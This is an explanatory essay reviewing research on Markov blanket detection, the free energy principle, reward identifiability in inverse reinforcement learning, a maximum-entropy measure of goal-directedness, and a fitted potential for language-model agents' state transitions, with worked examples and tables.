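### Finding blankets in data

Critics had also pointed out that a flame keeps its identity while its matter is constantly replaced, so no fixed set of particles can be its boundary. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) developed an algorithm that lets the boundary move. At each moment, it labels every observed element as internal, boundary or external. An element can't switch from internal to external without first belonging to the boundary. The algorithm also fits a few hidden variables that summarise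 the behaviour of each group, and it favours the simplest description that accounts for the data.

In a simulated burning fuse, the best solution labelled the moving flame as the object, with a boundary at the front and back of the burning zone. Most runs on Newton's cradle, the toy with five hanging balls, produced one of two solutions, both sensible. In the first, the swinging balls are the object, the still balls are the environment, and the boundary exists only briefly, during collisions. In the second, the still balls are the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other.

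The algorithm shows that a blanket can move and exchange matter with its surroundings, which answers the objection about flames, at least in simulations. Beck and Ramstead largely agree with the critics that there are too many blankets. They write that the presence of a blanket indicates only a possible way to divide a system, and that choosing the best one requires a principle from outside the free energy principle. They use simplicity as that principle, because good labels make the data less surprising to the person modelling the system, not to the object itself.

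The fuse result also fits poorly with the idea that internal states represent the environment. The hidden variable for the environment tracked the flame's position best, while the internal variable mostly tracked the heat released. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that the current version of their method can't reliably make predictions, partly because it assumes linear dynamics and so treats nonlinear effects as noise.

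### Does the principle predict behaviour?

The steady-state form of the principle is false as a claim about every persisting system. The four blocks settle into a steady state and have a Markov blanket, but their average internal state can't represent a belief about the outside. The path-based form is true of any system that meets the conditions, but it doesn't determine which behaviour the system shows. A moth that approaches the lamp and a moth that avoids it could both satisfy it, with different beliefs and preferences.

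The conditions themselves can be tested, as Pearson's simulation shows. But if a proposed boundary fails, a defender can conclude that the principle doesn't apply to it and look for another boundary.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr call the principle itself just a theoretical exercise, which becomes more useful once someone writes down a generative model. Researchers can then test that model, as in the earlier temperature example. The 2013 lemma could fail without affecting such models. Biehl and colleagues say their critique doesn't apply to work that assumes from the outset that an agent minimises free energy.

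The principle of least action in mechanics has a similar status, since it predicts nothing until a physicist specifies the energies. But a single expression for gravitational energy covers falling stones, tides and planets, whereas researchers in active inference usually write a new generative model for each task. The free energy principle gives these models a common notation and may suggest which ones to try. If a model predicts an animal's behaviour, that is evidence for the particular expectations and precisions in the model, but not for the principle, which would have been compatible with the opposite result.

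## Recovering the functional from behaviour

Researchers can usually observe what an animal or a trained program does, but not what it minimises. Inverse optimal control infers a cost from behaviour, as in the studies of reaching. Machine learning researchers call the same problem inverse reinforcement learning when they look for a reward. Without restrictions on the cost, some cost will fit any behaviour, so a fit tells us something about the agent only if the costs allowed are restricted enough that the search could have failed.

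### Some reward always fits

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if the reward is constant, every action is optimal. If an agent instead receives a reward of 1 whenever it does what a given policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, that policy is the only optimal one, however strange it is.

Random behaviour is just as easy to explain. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an agent maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its actions. Any policy π that gives every action some probability is optimal for this agent if the reward for action a in state s is λ log π(a|s). The agent then scores zero at each step if it follows π, and any other policy lowers its score by λ times that policy's KL divergence from π. For example, at λ = 1, a robot that turns left 70 per cent of the time and right otherwise is optimal if the reward is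 −0.36 for a left turn and −1.20 for a right turn.

### A rule that no quadratic cost explains

Suppose a point drifts away from zero unless something pushes it back:

dx/dt = x + u

Under the rule u = −kx, the point moves at (1 − k)x, so it returns to zero for any gain k above 1. Let the running cost be qx² + ru², with q at least zero and r above zero. Starting from x = 1, the point follows e^(−(k−1)t), which gives these totals over all time:

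| Gain k | Total squared distance | Total squared control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A gain of 3 keeps the point closer to zero than a gain of 2 but takes more effort, so it is better for some choices of q and r. A gain of 1.5 is worse than a gain of 2 in both columns, because the weaker push returns the point to zero more slowly and has to resist the drift for longer. It still brings the point to zero, but no choice of q and r makes it optimal.

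The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives the full range of optimal gains. Trying V = Sx² turns it into

0 = min over u of [qx² + ru² + 2Sx(x + u)]

The minimum is at u = −(S/r)x, so k = S/r, and substituting this back gives

k² − 2k = q/r

The solution that brings the point to zero is k = 1 + √(1 + q/r), which is at least 2 when q/r ≥ 0. It equals 2 when q = 0, provided that we require the point to return to zero. Without that requirement, doing nothing would minimise the functional. A gain of 1.5 would require q/r = −0.75, which means that being far from zero would lower the functional's value.

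Cao and colleagues trace this kind of question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by observing optimal policies. Here we can recover only the ratio of the coefficients, which is 3 for a gain of 3.

The result depends on the form of the cost. Suppose we also allow a term in the product xu. The cost

(u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3xu + 2.25x²

is never negative, and it is zero whenever u = −1.5x, so the excluded gain is now optimal. The same trick works for every gain, because this cost just penalises departures from the rule. One extra term is enough to make the claim empty again.

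The choice between such costs matters when conditions change. If the observed gain is 3, both 3x² + u² and (u + 3x)² explain it perfectly. If the drift is then removed, so that dx/dt = u, the first cost predicts that the gain will fall to √3, about 1.73, while the second still predicts 3. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a forecaster needs to know what people want as well as how they have behaved.

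### What a policy leaves undetermined

Even an accurate record of a policy is compatible with many rewards. Let Φ be any function that gives a number to each state. Potential shaping replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole trajectory, the term γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the term −Φ(s) from the next. The total changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't affect. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every Markov decision process.

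Suppose the delivery robot has a cost of 1 for delivering on a full battery, 4 for recharging a low one and 3 for delivering on a low one. Potential shaping with γ = ½, using the lowest attainable total discounted costs of 3.2 from full and 5.6 from low as Φ, changes these costs to 0, 0 and 0.2. The robot therefore behaves exactly the same whether recharging has a cost of 4, as in the original costs, or a cost of 0 with a small penalty for delivering on a low battery, as in the shaped ones.

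In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out everything that an optimal policy does not determine. This includes the value of each state and how bad each inferior action is. The 0.2 could equally be 0.001 or 1,000, since the robot never limps in any of these cases.

A soft-optimal policy, which takes better actions more often but not always, gives more away. If we know the temperature λ, the odds of two actions tell us how much better one is than the other. Taking the logarithm of the softmax policy and rearranging gives

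r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a)·V(s′)

Cao and colleagues prove that we can replace V in the formula with any function of the state. The formula then gives a reward under which the observed policy π is optimal and the chosen function is the true value function. The policy therefore determines the reward only up to the choice of value function.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom undetermined. The ambiguity arises because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and the odds of choosing it reflect only the combined effect.

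### Learning more from a second policy

An agent with a different discount factor weighs these two effects differently, so a second policy can separate them. Suppose the battery robot is soft-optimal with λ = 1, and we know λ and the transition probabilities but not the costs of 1, 4 and 3.

With γ = 0, the robot's choice depends only on immediate cost, and it limps 73.1 per cent of the time when its battery is low. The log-odds of limping are 1, so recharging must cost 1 more than limping. With γ = ½, the robot limps only 52.4 per cent of the time, and the log-odds fall to 0.10. The drop of 0.90 must come from the discounted advantage of having a full battery at the next step, so V(low) is 1.8 higher than V(full). The formula above, with costs in place of rewards, then shows that limping costs 2 more than a delivery on a full battery.

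We now know all three costs apart from a constant added to each, which never affects what this robot does. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies are enough in general if the agents share a reward, their discount factors or environments differ suitably, and the actions have sufficiently varied effects on what happens next. In practice the two situations also need to be quite different. If the second discount factor were 0.49 instead of 0, the two policies would be almost identical, and small errors in the measured probabilities would produce large errors in the costs.

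A deadline can replace a second discount factor in recovering the reward. On the last step the agent has no future to consider, so we can infer its immediate rewards from its choices. We can then infer how it values later states from its earlier choices. This works only if the reward stays the same over time and we know any final reward. It also fails if the agent moves in a fixed rhythm. Suppose a robot alternates between the depot and the street at each step, whatever it does. With γ = ½, we can add 1 to every reward at the depot and subtract 2 from every reward on the street without changing the robot's behaviour.

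Another approach assumes that the reward depends only on the state, which can be tested against behaviour. If two corridors lead to the same room, a soft-optimal agent with such a reward must use them equally often. If the agent takes one of them 70 per cent of the time, no state-only reward explains its behaviour. Cao and colleagues give the general test as a system of linear equations, usually with more equations than unknowns, so many policies fail the test.

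Less restricted rewards cause problems when researchers reuse them in a new environment. At the fork, for example, the robot's choices depend only on the average cost of turning left, in minutes. The first row below gives the true costs, and the other two rows have the same average.

| Cost if open | Cost if shut | Average, door shut 10% of the time | Average, door shut 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
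| 2 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 30 | 3 | 15 |

Turning right always takes 4 minutes. In a building where the door is shut half the time, the second row wrongly predicts that the robot will still turn left. Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large if a reward may depend on the next state. Such a reward can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still have any average value wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

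Researchers can also ask people to compare pieces of behaviour instead of watching them act. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons with mistakes can be more informative than comparisons without any. If someone always prefers the better option, their choices show only how the options rank. But if people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and the error rate follows a known formula, researchers can use that rate to calculate the difference in value. Unlimited comparisons of this kind between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition.

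All these results assume we know how the agent turns rewards into choices, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people seldom follow the formulas exactly. In the battery example, if λ were 2 but we assumed it was 1, every cost difference we recovered would be half its true size.

### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

Since some reward always fits an agent's behaviour, it may be more useful to ask how much a particular reward helps to predict that behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this as maximum entropy goal-directedness. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it.

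The calculation starts from a utility function U, which plays the part of the reward. For each temperature λ, let π_λ be the soft-optimal policy for U. The score of an observed policy π is

max over λ of E_π[Σ (log π_λ(a|s) − log(1/N))]

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions and N is the number of actions available at each. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does.

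In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The soft-optimal policy with the same success rate gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The score measures how strongly each decision, on average, supports the hypothesis that the mouse is seeking cheese over the hypothesis that it moves at random. For the 80 per cent mouse, 24 decisions would typically multiply the odds in favour of cheese-seeking by about 100.

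Because the calculation uses the best λ, doubling the utility doesn't change the score. This avoids the problem that behaviour can't separate the scale of a cost from the temperature. MacDermott and colleagues also let λ be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too. They regard this as reasonable because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident.

When researchers don't know the utility, they can search for the one with the highest score. They must limit what the utility can depend on, or the emptiness problem returns. If it can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own output text would tell us little.

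The score depends on the choice of variables, even in the simple example. A mouse that always goes left scores zero for utilities that depend on whether it gets the cheese, because it gets the cheese half the time, but it scores 0.69 for utilities that depend on where it ends up. A low score may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong variables.

A high score doesn't identify a final goal either. If an agent's actions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for the best utility function on that state as for the best one on the outcome. Researchers can therefore detect goals for next week by measuring the agent's effects on tomorrow, but they can't use the score to distinguish a means from an end.

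MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid called CliffWorld. The agent gains 10 at the goal, loses 10 on cliff squares and loses 1 elsewhere, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. The first experiment used policies that choose some actions at random, and the second used optimal policies for goals covering one to four squares. For each policy, they calculated the score for the true reward and used a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that scored highest.

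| Policy | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.091 |

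The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets larger, because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. The score for the best utility stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. The search missed the best utility in the first row, where it should have scored at least 37.8 because the true reward is itself a utility over squares.

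In the fifth row, the agent followed the reward-maximising policy nine times in ten and otherwise acted at random, yet the true reward scored only 2.4, while a fitted utility scored 26.1. The likely reason is that a soft-optimal agent makes harmful mistakes less often than harmless ones, whereas this agent makes both equally often. A soft-optimal agent that is otherwise competent would very rarely step towards the cliff. The measure therefore tests an assumption about mistakes as well as the goal, and the utility that best predicts behaviour may not be the one that produced it.

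These experiments are small, and MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to become difficult in large environments. It also requires running other policies in the agent's environment. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference sends them to different places.

In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues had already proposed another way to deal with emptiness. They calculate the probability that a system is an agent with a goal rather than a device, and give simpler utilities a higher prior probability. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera published a related paper, *Towards measuring goal-directedness in AI systems*, shortly after MacDermott's.

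### A potential for language-model agents

Song and colleagues also work backwards from behaviour, but they recover a potential instead of a reward. Holding fixed the agent's probability T(g←f) of hopping from state f to state g, they find the potential V that minimises

S = Σ T(g←f) · exp(−½[V(f) − V(g)])

With only two states, setting the slope of S to zero gives

V(f) − V(g) = log(T(g←f)/T(f←g))

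The potential then matches the measured log-ratio exactly, whatever the ratio is. The same holds for more states if the two-way connections form no loops. Claude Sonnet 4.5's connections formed none in the word task, where the letters of each word must add up to 100. Starting from "personal", it produced "attitude" all 3,500 times, while "attitude" led to "personal" in 31 of 3,542 attempts. The potential of "personal" is therefore ln(3542/31) = 4.7 higher. Every other two-way connection also involved "attitude", so there was no second route for checking the fitted values.

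The theory can be tested on loops, because it requires the ratios of forward to reverse probability around a loop to multiply to 1. If the hop from A to B is twice as likely as its reverse, and the hop from B to C is three times as likely as its reverse, then the hop from C to A must be one-sixth as likely as its reverse. The 140 loops in the GPT-5 Nano word data and 620 loops in the data from the agent that proposes formulas passed this test.

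An agent can fail this test. Song and colleagues built a control agent whose states were random strings of digits. The model predicted the next number, which then seeded a new random string. The loops in these data didn't satisfy the condition, which suggests that detailed balance depends on the model understanding the states.

Passing the test is still fairly weak evidence for any single loop. In the word task, the average observed hop between two particular words occurred about twice in 20,000 attempts. Even if all six hops in a loop had occurred five times, the forward product could be three times the reverse product and the difference would still be within one standard error.

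A more serious limitation is that both tests need hops in both directions. The formula agent's 50,228 recorded transitions included 1,317 pairs of states with enough hops each way to compare and 18,935 pairs with hops in one direction only, so the researchers could measure the ratio for about one connected pair in fifteen. An agent that always went round a loop from A to B to C and back to A would violate detailed balance as strongly as possible, but the tests would miss this because the agent would produce no two-way pairs. Song and colleagues checked the one-way pairs against a limit on how large the ratio could be, and most satisfied it, but most of these pairs had only one observed hop.

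Two reference values help interpret the correlation between the fitted potential and the measured log-ratios. The floor comes from sending each agent's hops to random destinations and fitting a new potential. The ceiling comes from simulated hops that obey detailed balance, in the same numbers as the real ones.

| Agent | Two-way pairs | Floor | Measured | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 1,317 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
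| Words adding up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Words adding up to a multiple of 10 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Random strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Random strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The agents with meaningful states all have higher correlations than the random ones, but the gap between 0.58 and 0.43 is modest, and two of the tasks have too few pairs to be informative. The floor is also an imperfect comparison because the randomised data lose most of their two-way pairs. With thousands of states and random destinations, transitions seldom run both ways between the same two states. Keeping the pairs and shuffling their ratios would show more directly how much of the 0.92 comes from the fitting.

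When Song and colleagues kept only the best-sampled formulas, those with at least 50 recorded hops, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.82, and the errors became slightly larger than sampling alone would produce. They attribute this to fitting one potential to all the data. It could also mean that detailed balance holds only approximately, which they accept.

Song and colleagues used an automated search of 4,000 rounds to find an explicit expression for the potential, with 49 parameters that describe features such as a formula's complexity. The potential fell on 69.56 per cent of the frequent hops, compared with about half expected by chance. A simple rule, such as "the agent moves to shorter formulas", would be a fairer baseline than chance, but the paper doesn't compare the potential with one. Hops to a lower potential also didn't always lead to formulas that fitted the data better, so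 the potential differs from the score that the agent was supposed to improve.

Song and colleagues ran all the extra tasks and controls, so these are not an independent replication. The paper's boldest claim is that different models and prompts may share the same potential. The formula agent's data can't establish this because they mix several models. A direct test would fit the potential to one model's hops and use it to predict the direction of another model's hops.
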